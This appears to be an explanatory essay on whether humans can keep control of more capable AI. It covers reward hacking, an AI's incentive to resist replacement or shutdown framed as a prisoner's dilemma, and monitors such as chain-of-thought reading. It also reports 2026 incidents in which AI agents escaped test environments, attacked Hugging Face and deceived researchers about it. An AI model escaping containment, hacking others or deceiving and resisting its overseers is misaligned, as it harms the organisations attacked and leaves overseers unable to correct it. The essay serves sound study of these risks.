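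The researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make the optimistic case in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. A parent or an employer can reward, punish and explain, but can't directly change anyone's brain. Developers can read and change all of the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a neural network behaves. Training uses a method called gradient descent, which works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have improved the system's answer, then adjusts all the weights slightly. Developers can also run the same system through thousands of invented situations and erase its memory after each one. Belrose and Pope expect AI to learn human values early in training, because those values appear throughout the text it learns from. They put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 percent.

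Grace gives a similar reason for hope, which is that AI might learn human values accurately. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about AI, argued that human values are fragile, so that an AI given all of them except boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace replies that image software trained on photographs almost never leaves the nose off a face, though a child drawing from memory may. She thinks an AI that learned her values as well as AI learns faces might act on them better than she does. She also points out that people's values already differ, so rule by an AI whose values were slightly off might be no worse than rule by other people.

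Errors in a generated face are easy to see, but checking a system's goals is much harder, because many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways in which training can go wrong. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. One system was rewarded for earning points in a boat-racing game, which seemed a reasonable measure of success, but it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Second, even if the reward is right, the system may learn a goal that matches it only in the situations it met in training. Another system learned to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and picked up shields for protection. When researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields.

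Both mistakes were easy to see and did no harm. But a system that understood its own training could behave well until people released it, and then pursue something else. Access to its weights would help only if someone could work out the system's goal from billions of numbers. Belrose and Pope's argument has a strength here, because gradient descent works without anyone understanding the weights. However, it corrects only the errors that show up in the training score. Carlsmith finds the record of evolution sobering, because natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception to avoid having children.

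Also, a few companies under pressure from one another choose which AI to build, rather than humanity as a whole. Bales and colleagues grant that a catastrophe would be bad for business, so even a company that cares only about profit has a reason to invest in safety. But competition rewards speed, and some developers may not believe in the danger, just as some people are unconcerned about climate change.

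A misaligned AI could face its own version of the gorilla problem. Bales and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself if it couldn't control the goals of its improved successor. That reluctance might slow a misaligned AI down.

Humans can design the AI that may surpass them, a large advantage that gorillas never had. But the design has to work before anyone can rely on it. People who trained an AI badly and gave it a great deal of power might be only slightly better off than if they had no say in its design.

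### People with AI tools

Gorillas have never had human tools to compete with us, whereas people competing with AI would always have AI tools. Grace therefore calls human-level ability a moving target. An AI agent making pictures in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 with the latest image software. If people keep getting AI's abilities as tools, AI agents may never have an overwhelming lead. Humans would then lose control more slowly, if at all, and governments could offset the remaining gap, for example by subsidising human involvement.

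In some contests, the two sides' tools would also cancel each other out. Grace imagines AI prosecutors facing AI defence lawyers, with verdicts staying much the same, and advertisements becoming cleverer while customers learn to resist them.

Grace sees three advantages that an agent might have over a person with a tool. First, developers might be unable to build an equally capable tool without producing an agent. Second, an agent can take its final goal into account at every step, whereas a tool does one part of the job without reference to that goal. Third, abilities inside one's own mind are quicker to use. Someone good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries but is no better at buying a house, because anyone spending that much will take the time to find a calculator. She therefore expects agents to do best in fast exchanges, and thinks people with tools might still do most of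 the advanced science.

But a large task can consist of many small ones, and then the time people take adds up. Suppose a research project would take people 100 days, 10 of which they spend on decisions. One team gives AI everything except the decisions, while a rival team also lets the AI decide, which it does as well as people do.

| Speed of AI compared with people | Days if people make the decisions | Days if AI makes them | Cost of keeping people |
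|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55 | 50 | 1.1 times as long |
| 10 times | 19 | 10 | 1.9 times as long |
| 50 times | 11.8 | 2 | 5.9 times as long |

Keeping people in charge barely delays a team at first, but once AI works at 50 times human speed, a rival without people in charge finishes almost six projects in the time that team takes to finish one. Fortunately, the pressure to remove people is weakest while AI is slow and least trustworthy, but it grows as AI gets faster.

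In chess, people have already gone from being useful partners to computers to adding little. In 2005, two American amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs. As the programs improved, the human partner contributed less, until overruling the machine was usually a mistake. Research is much less clearly defined than chess, so people may be useful in it for far longer. In cyberattacks or missile defence, the time to act may pass before a person has read the warning.

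Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that companies should train AI specifically to do research with people, rather than aim for AI that improves itself without them. People and AI would work together on tasks from choosing problems and designing experiments to working out why something failed. AI became good at programming partly because companies measured and trained that skill, and Weston and Foerster think it would get better at collaboration in the same way. They use "co-superintelligence" to mean that people's knowledge and abilities would grow along with the AI's.

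Weston and Foerster claim that this would be faster and safer than self-improving AI. It might be faster because AI can't yet do the whole job alone, and safer because people could steer at each step. But they also expect AI eventually to far surpass humans on every measure. Keeping people involved would then slow the work, and companies would have to do it for safety alone. Weston and Foerster want humans to remain a necessary part of all decision-making, but their paper, which reports no experiments, doesn't explain what would make companies accept the delay.

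Even a perfect partnership would leave open whether people could judge the advice of a system far more capable than they are.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People often respond to the idea that a superintelligence might trade with humans by saying that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023) argues that people misunderstand why. They assume that ants have nothing worth buying, or that people could simply take whatever they have. But ants could clean the insides of pipes, find leaks, mend small cracks and chase away pests, and nobody can force them to do that work.

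Grace guesses that $5 a day would hire a million ants, since they eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. Meat ants can strip the carcass of a small marsupial in a few weeks, which is about 70 grams a day. She estimates that the floor of a small cafeteria collects less than 50 grams of crumbs a day, so the ants could clear it for $5 a day. Human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour.

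People can't make a deal with ants because no one can tell the ants that they'll get honey if they leave the kitchen and poison if they stay. AI and humans can talk to each other, so they don't face this obstacle. They wouldn't need to share every concept to make a deal, since an offer as simple as "go over there and we won't kill you" could save both sides a lot of trouble.

People could negotiate with AI for themselves, whereas gorillas could never offer to stay out of the fields in return for a larger forest. Conservationists in effect bargained for the gorillas, with income from tourism as the payment.

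But being able to talk also makes threats possible. Nobody can enslave ants, partly because nobody can tell them what will happen if they disobey. Slave owners could threaten people, and they took by force the kind of skilled work that Grace says humans can't get from ants. European settlers in North America also traded with the people already living there, often for generations, and still took most of their land. Communication lets two sides bargain, but the stronger side has to prefer the bargain to what it could get by force.

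Grace also concedes that ants can do many things people can't, while AI may one day do everything people can. Humans would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans. She thinks this might happen well after AI has become very powerful, which would leave people with some niche work for a while.

### Legal rights for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, ask what would make a powerful AI prefer a bargain to conflict. Under current law, AI systems are their makers' property. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. An AI that expects this has a strong reason to resist, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in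 which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, though both would prefer peace.

The table illustrates this with invented payoffs. In each cell, the first number is how well humans do and the second is how well the AI does.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *Humans keep the peace* | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| *Humans attack* | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. The AI's payoffs are the same. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if neither had attacked.

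Threatening the AI with punishment would change little, because it already expects people to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either. Salib and Goldstein argue that people couldn't credibly promise to respect such a right as AI grew more powerful, and that the right would help one side only at the other's expense.

One proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. Courts can enforce small deals, such as one in which people might offer computing time and an AI might offer a cure for a cancer. A single contract for peace would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. Each small deal leaves both sides slightly better off, and billions of them could be worth far more to either side than a victory that ended trade.

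Suppose trade adds 5 to each side's payoff as long as both keep the peace. The first cell becomes 8, 8, and neither side can gain by attacking a peaceful partner. But if either side expects an attack, its best choice is still to attack. In this example, trade makes peace stable once it exists but doesn't create the trust needed to begin it. The gains also have to last, because if people eventually had so little to sell that trade added less than 1 to the AI's payoff, the AI would again do better by attacking.

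Property would also make punishment possible, because an AI that owned something could lose it. Salib and Goldstein think lawmakers could then impose duties on AIs and fine any that broke them. They don't think AIs would need political rights, and they admit that a catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways under their proposal.

Giving AIs property and legal standing is meant to leave them with less reason to fight, but it would also remove one of the obstacles to their gaining power, a risk gorillas never had to consider. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs would be less likely to use these rights against humans than people fear. That seems plausible while courts and police can overrule any AI that breaks a contract. An AI that no court could restrain would keep its promises only as long as it benefited from doing so.

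### What people could still sell

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on humans having something to offer. It relies partly on comparative advantage, an idea from international trade theory. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than a rival would, even if the rival is better at making everything.

Suppose that in one day an AI copy can analyse 100 blood samples or write 20 legal letters, while a person can analyse 1 sample or write 2 letters. The copy is 100 times as fast at analysing samples and 10 times as fast at writing letters. But in the time it takes to write one letter, the copy could analyse 5 samples, while the person could analyse only half a sample. If the person writes 2 letters that the copy would have written, the copy can spend that tenth of its day analysing 10 more samples. The person analyses 1 fewer, so together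 they analyse 9 more. Both are better off if the person receives more than half a sample but fewer than 5 samples for each letter.

What the person can earn depends on how easily someone could add another copy.

| | Machines are scarce | Machines are easy to add |
|---|---|---|
| Price of analysing one sample | $10 | $0.10 |
| Price of one copy for a day | $1,000 | $10 |
| Price of having a copy do the person's day's work | $100 | $1 |
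| What the person needs to live for a day | $10 | $10 |

If machines are scarce, an employer would have to give up $100 worth of analysis to have a copy write the 2 letters, so the person can charge up to $100 a day and live well. If anyone can add a copy for $10 a day, competition pushes down the price of a sample, and the tenth of a day a copy needs to write the letters costs only $1. The person could still find work at 90 cents a day, because comparative advantage hasn't disappeared, but couldn't live on that when food and shelter cost $10.

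The economist Pascual Restrepo reached a more general result of this kind in 2025. In his model, wages move towards the cost of the computing power that could replace a worker's skills. A low wage might still be enough to live on if AI made necessities cheap too, but food and housing need land and energy, which AI also uses.

Noah Smith makes the best-known case that people could keep their jobs for this reason. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, assumes that AI may become better than people at everything. In his example, an hour's appointment is worth $1,000 with an AI doctor and $200 with a human one, but the same computing power could produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. The AI should therefore do the engineering and leave the patient to the human, even though it is the better doctor. Smith adds that this would still hold if AI became more abundant,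 because a richer society would find more valuable things for it to do.

Smith's argument requires a limit on AI that doesn't also limit people. Computing power could be such a limit, since human brains don't run on chips. Smith notes that the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have barely changed, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of chips. But people also need energy and land. If AI's owners could outbid everyone else for both, people might be unable to afford food, much as horses lost their stables and keepers to more profitable uses. Smith also mentions Indian famines of the late 1800s, which were probably made worse by growing crops for export.

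When Smith reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026, he stressed that he had said good jobs were possible, not guaranteed. He now saw the main economic danger as AI taking too much land and energy, and favoured laws to stop data centres from doing so.

Steve Newman, a software engineer, had raised objections in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, within days of the original essay. He argued that most work uses up something besides the worker's time. A patient wouldn't choose a human surgeon with a lower success rate than an AI's, even if the human worked for free, and a company wouldn't put a careless driver in an expensive van. Explaining a job to a person might also take longer than having an AI do it, and a person's comparative advantage might move to a new occupation faster than anyone could retrain.

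One reader answered that AI's time would be so valuable that customers would settle for lower quality. That may be true of haircuts but is harder to believe of surgery. Newman's most important objection is that Smith changes his argument partway through. Smith begins by saying that people will stay in work for economic reasons, but ends with a political claim, which may be right, that governments will not let them starve.

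Other critics argue more narrowly that comparative advantage does not guarantee anyone a living. *Why I'm worried about job loss* notes that it does not predict wages, the number of jobs or who gets the profits. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, people may always prefer human athletes and entertainers, but no economic law ensures that there will be enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one.

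*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that human work will keep its value, and not only because of comparative advantage. Horses were almost perfect substitutes for engines and, unlike people, couldn't use new technology to become more productive. People also own the AIs and would spend some of the profits on things that other people make. The essay calls this argument plausible and consistent with history but concedes that it is not a mathematical deduction.

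### Owning everything at the start

A person who owns enough machines doesn't need a wage. Humans also own the land under the data centres and the power stations that supply them, and they run the courts that decide who owns what. Humans did not recognise gorillas as owners of the forest they lived in. To get land, an AI would at first have to buy it, get someone to buy it on its behalf, or break the law.

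Although humans own the world's wealth, the poorer half of adults hold only about 2 percent of it, so most people would have to rely on their governments for a share of AI's profits. Owning the most valuable property of one era also doesn't guarantee power in the next. In 1800 landowners dominated the British Parliament. Over the next century industry outgrew farming, imported grain reduced the rents they collected, and millions of other people gained the vote. Many landowning families kept their estates, and hardly any lost them by force, but they no longer ran the country.

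In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that something similar could happen to humanity as a whole. They argue that large institutions serve people partly because people vote and buy things, but also because institutions depend on people to do the work. If AI did the work instead, that last reason would weaken. Their argument doesn't require an AI that plots to take over, or even one that disobeys.

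Companies pay wages because they need workers, and make what people want because workers spend their wages on what companies sell. If AI did most of the work, a growing share of income would go to its owners, and more production would serve them or the AI industry. This would happen even if no manager decided to neglect ordinary customers, because those customers would have less to spend.

States also need people, because they tax their citizens' earnings and rely on soldiers and officials who can strike or refuse an order. A government that drew its revenue from a few AI companies and used AI for its police, army and offices would depend much less on its citizens' cooperation. It could still hold elections, but dissatisfied citizens would have fewer ways to pressure it to respond.

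Kulveit and colleagues also include culture. Songs, arguments and customs have always needed people to create them and pass them on, so those that obviously harm people have tended to die out. AI could produce most of this culture, choose what each person sees, and increasingly exchange it with other AIs. Ideas could then spread because they benefit the systems that spread them.

Today, people can use one of these institutions to correct another, as when voters regulate companies or newspapers expose governments. Kulveit and colleagues worry that all of them would change at once and in the same direction. For instance, rich AI companies could lobby for looser rules and pay for media that makes those rules seem sensible. A country that held back could fall behind its rivals, so each might go ahead even if all of them would prefer to wait.

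This helps answer one of Grace's objections. She rewrites the argument for AI risk with "corporations" in place of AI and finds it fits suspiciously well. Corporations pursue goals that differ from most people's, seek power, and can do far more than any individual, but people have mostly kept them under control. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, this is partly because corporations have always needed human workers and customers, so the precedent would become less reassuring as corporations came to need fewer of either.

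The account may underestimate how much people protect those whose work nobody needs. Most rich countries spend more on pensioners than on almost anyone else, and they also support people too ill to work. But pensioners vote, and their children pay taxes, so their treatment is an imperfect guide to how people would be treated in a society where hardly anyone works.

Another objection is that the power would go to a small number of owners, who are still human. That would be a disaster for nearly everyone else, but humans would remain the most powerful species. However, the owners might not keep their power if competition pushed them to gradually hand over decisions to AI, as in Hendrycks' account.

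Loyal AI advisers might also help people by warning them that they were losing influence and helping them organise. If everyone had one, people would be in a much better position than British landowners were. But advice wouldn't restore the bargaining power of people whom nobody needed, so they would have to act on it before they lost that power.

The argument also matters for Smith's defence of human jobs, because he trusts governments to keep enough land and energy for people. That trust seems reasonable in a democracy today. But if governments came to depend on AI companies for most of their revenue, they would find it hardest to impose the limits Smith wants when people most needed them.

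Countries that depend on oil provide some evidence, because their governments also have a source of income that needs few workers. Many of them are autocracies that spend generously on their citizens but give them little say in government. But Norway is rich in oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It adopted a constitution in 1814 and had given all men and women the vote by 1913, decades before it found its first large oil field in 1969.

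## Whether the less intelligent can control the more intelligent

People own the data centres, make the laws and decide how to train AI, but these advantages help only if people can use them to control systems more intelligent than themselves. Gorillas provide little evidence about whether that is possible, because they never controlled humans. Cases in which a less capable party directs a more capable one provide better evidence.

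### Four kinds of control

Control over an AI system includes setting its goals, noticing when it deviates from them, correcting the deviations and switching it off. Similarly, a company can tell a delivery driver where to go, find out whether she went, send her back if she didn't, and dismiss her. Someone can have one kind of control without the others. A smoke alarm lets a family notice a fire but doesn't put it out, and a factory worker can press an emergency stop without knowing what has gone wrong.

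*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, which would happen anyway, and a lottery winner doesn't control the draw. The paper lists four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, as in a heating system with a thermostat. They also need enough capacity to overcome obstacles, since a weak heater can't keep a room warm in a blizzard. Finally, the people or machines they rely on must have goals close enough to their own.

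By this definition, people could lose control of AI and still control what they care about. The delivery company doesn't decide when its driver changes gear, but it can make sure the parcels arrive. Similarly, people might understand little of what an AI did and still get the harvests and medicines they wanted. Conversely, if AI-generated evidence swamped the courts, judges would find it harder to reach correct verdicts, even though no AI had gained control of anything.

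The comparison between humans and gorillas mainly casts doubt on the kinds of control that an opponent can resist. A more intelligent AI might hide what it was doing, undo corrections or prevent its own shutdown, and it could have reason to try if this helped it achieve its goals. People would still set its original goals, which gorillas never did for humans, but they might be unable to change those goals later.

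The requirement of enough capacity gives a more precise reason for concern. In 1956 Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), published what he called the law of requisite variety. In its simplest form, if a controller faces D different disturbances and has R different responses, the number of different outcomes, O, has a lower limit:

O ≥ D/R

Suppose an AI could go wrong in 1,000 ways and its overseers had 50 possible responses. The overseers would want only one outcome, but at least 20 (1,000 divided by 50) would remain possible. A more intelligent AI could presumably do more things, so the number of ways it could go wrong would rise while the number of responses stayed much the same.

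However, this formula assumes that no response has the same result against two different disturbances. An off switch breaks that assumption, because it stops all 1,000 in the same way. But it also stops the AI's useful work, so a society as dependent on machines as the one Kaczynski described might never dare to use it.

### The baby and its mother

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that the only model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). Hinton attributes this control to the mother's instincts and to social pressure on her to look after the baby.

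A baby has real but narrow control over its mother. It can wake her at night and cry until she brings what it needs. But it can't decide where the family lives or whether she goes back to work, and it can't dismiss her. She also overrules it for its own good, for example by having it vaccinated.

Mothers care for their babies largely because of evolution. Ancestors who neglected their young left fewer descendants, so natural selection favoured strong feelings of care. AI has no such history, so its developers would have to produce the same effect in another way.

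Even evolved parental care has limits. In the nineteenth century, European parents left tens of thousands of babies a year at foundling hospitals, often because they were too poor to keep them, and many of the babies died. If developers gave an AI something like maternal care, they would need to know whether it would last when looking after people took a lot of resources.

### Parasites, ministers and shareholders

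Controlling something doesn't always require being more intelligent than it. Some parasites steer their hosts without any intelligence. One fungus makes an infected ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws onto a leaf or twig, then kills the ant and releases spores from its body. The rabies virus often makes animals aggressive, which helps it spread through bites.

Some parasites can control more intelligent hosts because they have access to the host's body and natural selection has had a very long time to discard the variants that failed. Developers have similar advantages when they train an AI, since they can change its weights directly. But a fungus that controls ants needs only a few specific actions from an ant that is about to die, while people want AI to do thousands of useful things for years. Ants also can't study the fungus and redesign themselves to resist it, while a very capable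 AI might study its training and redesign itself to resist that.

Voters and ministers routinely direct people who know more than they do. Swedish doctors, for example, scored higher on the army's cognitive test than members of parliament, yet parliament makes the laws that govern hospitals. A minister who doubts one expert can ask another, and experts can advance their careers by exposing each other's mistakes. The law also determines who makes the final decision.

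Political leaders can also dismiss experts, but the legal power to dismiss a general gives them little control if the soldiers follow the general. In April 1951, President Harry Truman removed General Douglas MacArthur from command during the Korean War, after MacArthur had publicly challenged his policy. MacArthur knew far more about commanding armies, but Truman had another general to replace him and the army obeyed. In Chile, President Salvador Allende appointed Augusto Pinochet to command the army in August 1973, and nineteen days later Pinochet helped to overthrow him.

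Rivalry would also help people control AI if systems from different companies checked one another and didn't cooperate against people. This check would be much weaker among copies of one model, which share the same flaws. Laws would help only as far as someone could enforce them. In some ways, dismissing an AI would be easier than dismissing a general, because an AI has no soldiers who grew up admiring it, but people would still need something else to do its work.

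Shareholders usually know much less about a company than its managers do. Auditors check the accounts for them, the board can replace the managers, and courts can punish fraud. Many companies also pay managers partly in shares, so the managers gain when shareholders do. These protections can fail for years. The American energy company Enron hid its debts while its auditor approved the accounts, until the company went bankrupt in December 2001.

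Auditing might carry over well to AI, because other AI systems could do much of the checking. Pay and punishment would influence an AI only if it valued what people could give it or take away.

| Who directs whom | Sets goals | Notices deviations | Corrects them | Can dismiss or switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies and mothers | Only immediate ones | Yes, if hungry or in pain | By crying | No |
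| Parasites and hosts | A few specific actions | No | No | No, though many kill the host |
| Ministers and experts | Yes | With help from other experts | Yes | Yes |
| Shareholders and managers | In broad terms, such as profit | Through auditors, sometimes late | Through the board | Yes, but slowly |
| Gorillas and humans | No | No | No | No |

Only ministers and shareholders have all four kinds of control, and they direct people of roughly their own intelligence. A good expert can explain the choices to a minister, but a chimpanzee could not follow a debate about hospital funding however patiently it was explained. Hinton is therefore wrong if he means that the less intelligent never control the more intelligent in any other way. But none of these cases combines a very large gap in intelligence with all four kinds of control.

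### Principals and agents

Economists have studied a related difficulty, the principal-agent problem, for decades. One party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has different interests and whose work the principal can't fully observe.

Suppose a homeowner hires a roofer. Careful work gives a 90 percent chance of a sound roof, careless work only 50 percent, and being careful costs the roofer an extra £1,000 in time and effort. If she could watch him, she could pay him £1,000 for working carefully. She can't judge roofing, so she instead offers a bonus, b, if the roof doesn't leak by spring. He will work carefully only if:

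0.9b − £1,000 ≥ 0.5b

The bonus must therefore be at least £2,500. On average he receives £2,250, which is £1,250 more than his extra effort costs him. Economists call this surplus an agency rent. She could avoid paying it by taking a deposit that he would lose if the roof leaked. Competition between roofers might also reduce it.

Suppose a cleverer roofer knows a cheap sealant that hides leaks until after the bonus is due, so that careless work has a 70 percent chance of looking sound. The bonus has to rise to £5,000, which costs her £4,500 on average. If a sound roof is worth £10,000 more to her than a leaky one, careful work now leaves her with £4,500 on average after the bonus. She would be better off offering no bonus and accepting careless work, which is worth £5,000. If the sealant made careless work look sound 90 percent of the time, no bonus would be large enough.

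In this example, the roofer's cleverness hurts the homeowner only because he uses it to hide poor work. If he used it to lay better roofs, she would benefit.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks this research gives reason for optimism about AI. He wrote *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* in reply to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who fears that AI will pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or fewer complaints to the police, until people lose any real influence over society. Hanson says that economists have not found smarter agents to be more of a problem, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict only modest rents. He doubts that a 12-year-old king or queen would be better off with stupid advisers.

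History provides examples on both sides. Louis XIV became king of France at four, and during his childhood Cardinal Mazarin governed capably, grew enormously rich and left him a stronger monarchy. Mazarin's fortune was largely what economists call an agency rent, the extra that an agent can take because the person he serves can't fully monitor him. Edward V became king of England in 1483, when he was 12. His uncle Richard, whose job was to protect him, took the throne within three months, and Edward was never seen after that summer.

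Hanson's argument therefore depends on what stops an agent from doing what Richard did. Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, says in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that Hanson relies on institutions or rivals to prevent AI from abusing its position, and that people can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI.

### Agents cleverer than their principals

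Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, looked for economic models in which the agent is more intelligent than the principal. After what they describe as extensive searching, including conversations with several specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Economists who study limited reasoning more often model a clever firm exploiting a customer or worker. Carlier and Davidson don't explain how they searched, as one reader complained, so others may be unable to repeat the search or check whether it missed papers.

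They also found that most models assume the principal knows everything the agent could do. A homeowner in such a model may not know whether the roofer used sealant, but she knows that sealant exists. But many fears about AI concern actions nobody has thought of. In an example from Russell's book, people ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. It invents a chemical process that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

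An economist could add such ignorance to a model, but Carlier and Davidson doubt that this would teach anyone much. If the model assumed that the agent had a disastrous option the principal didn't know about, disaster would follow almost immediately from the assumption. Hanson replied that simple models can still be useful, as supply and demand shows, and that critics can accuse any theory of resting on assumptions.

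Most of the models also assume that courts will enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson think this is reasonable for AI about as intelligent as people, since people would stop using systems that broke their contracts. One commenter doubted this, and people might keep using an unreliable system if it was profitable or if they noticed the problem too late.

Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't require unusually large agency rents, because AIs could earn ordinary ones, save them and use them much later to gain influence. When economists measure these rents, they count only what an agent takes while doing a job. If a bodyguard saved his wages, bought a gun and shot his employer, the murder wouldn't count. Carlier and Davidson suggest studying how rulers have protected themselves from their own guards, a problem that may resemble the risks from AI more closely than ordinary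 employment does.

The economic approach still has supporters. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, recommends studying contracts that don't cover every situation. A housekeeper who promises to keep the kitchen spotless knows not to throw away the food, but a machine given the same instruction might not. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the economic approach to AI systems that delegate work to one another, since delegation adds another agent whose work people can't fully observe.

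This research helps identify what makes delegation difficult. Hanson's list includes hidden actions, agents that are hard to replace, and agents that can easily coordinate. Copying would make an AI easier to replace but could also help AIs coordinate. Still, the research can't show that a much less intelligent principal would be safe, because economists have hardly studied that case.

### What happened in 2026

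In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Egan's *Godfather of AI* reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in August. In the best-known incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hinton, the agents also worked together to deceive the researchers about what they had done (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

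People nevertheless found out, stopped the agents and changed the safeguards, and OpenAI paused some of its training. No agent ended up in charge of anything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the agents in the Hugging Face attack respected the limit against manipulating people, though they ignored others. He also says that OpenAI's newer model, Astra, is significantly better aligned than Sol. On this evidence, people could still notice, correct and switch off AI in 2026.

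But they were slow to notice. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, the company identified its own agents as the likely culprits on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. In September OpenAI disclosed further intrusions, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. Nobody can count undetected incidents, so the known cases may overstate how good people are at noticing them.

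The incidents may also be evidence of weak precautions as much as of clever agents, since even mice escape from laboratories. The incidents are more worrying as evidence about the future, because people had trouble containing systems that were still worse than humans at many things.

Hinton said during a panel discussion in August that a defender has to stop every attack, since an attacker has to succeed only once. If safeguards stopped 99 percent of independent attempts, the chance of stopping 100 in a row would be only about 37 percent. This matters most if a single failure is permanent. People could learn from the failures of 2026 because they were not permanent, but Hinton warns that there would be no second chance after a takeover.

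Problems may also become harder to notice. Pachocki says OpenAI relies mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Developers avoid rewarding or punishing this text so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. He says OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on this method, partly because newer models can do more without written reasoning. He hopes researchers can improve the method and combine it with direct measurements of activity inside the network.

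### Tools or alien minds

By late 2026, leading figures in AI disagreed publicly about how seriously to take these problems. Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 percent. In September Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, said on a *New York Times* podcast that this figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied in an October interview with *The Guardian* that he was describing a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

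Huang has a point about the number, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate it. Hinton has also been badly wrong before. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, yet hospitals still need them. But he says that only a few years ago people dismissed rogue agents that communicated with one another as science fiction, and such agents now exist. A poor record of predicting when AI will advance also doesn't make the risk zero.

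The bus comparison leaves out what people would lose by not boarding. Hinton himself expects AI to produce much better drugs and cancer treatments, so refusing to build it would also lead to deaths. But passengers can usually wait for a safer bus, so the comparison is a better argument for delaying AI than for giving it up.

Huang and Hinton agree more than their exchange suggests. In the same podcast, Huang said that laboratories that can't control their AI shouldn't release it. They disagree mainly about how likely a loss of control is and whether companies can be trusted to prevent it. On the day *The Guardian* published its interview with Hinton, he and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and to record failures.

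*Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports on an event in August 2026 where Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, objected to the way Hinton describes AI. She called it a powerful tool that can do harm if people use it badly, and said she wanted "science, not science fiction" in the debate. Andrew Ng, who used to lead Google's AI research group Google Brain, also spoke there and criticised the story that AI is becoming "a separate species". Ng expects people to keep an advantage for decades because they know so much about their own lives and businesses that AI doesn't. Some of that advantage could disappear sooner if companies gave AI access to their meetings and messages.

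Calling AI a tool rightly keeps attention on the people who build and use it, but it doesn't settle whether they can control it. A chainsaw can injure its owner, but AI systems might also work together to conceal the harm they cause. Pachocki thinks people are used to seeing AI as a tool, but that some agents will pursue their own objectives. He argues that AI comes from a very different process from human intelligence, so nobody should assume that it shares human principles.

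Pachocki believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep developing AI at full speed for much longer. He wants governments to coordinate, and expects companies to slow down voluntarily until they have shared safety standards. Yet he says OpenAI is concentrating on AI that can improve itself, because he sees no other way to stay at the forefront. He thinks the best argument for moving quickly is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI.

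Each side has accused companies of serving their own interests. Ng says leading laboratories spread fear so that governments will restrict the freely available models that compete with theirs. Hinton says companies investing in AI want people to believe it won't go rogue or cause mass unemployment. Pachocki's warning is harder to explain as advertising, since he includes his own company among those that aren't ready.

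### Building in care for humans

Hinton doesn't think people can keep control of superintelligence by outthinking it. He proposes that developers instead give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it cares about people more than about itself. According to Fortune (2025), he compared future AIs to mothers and people to their babies.

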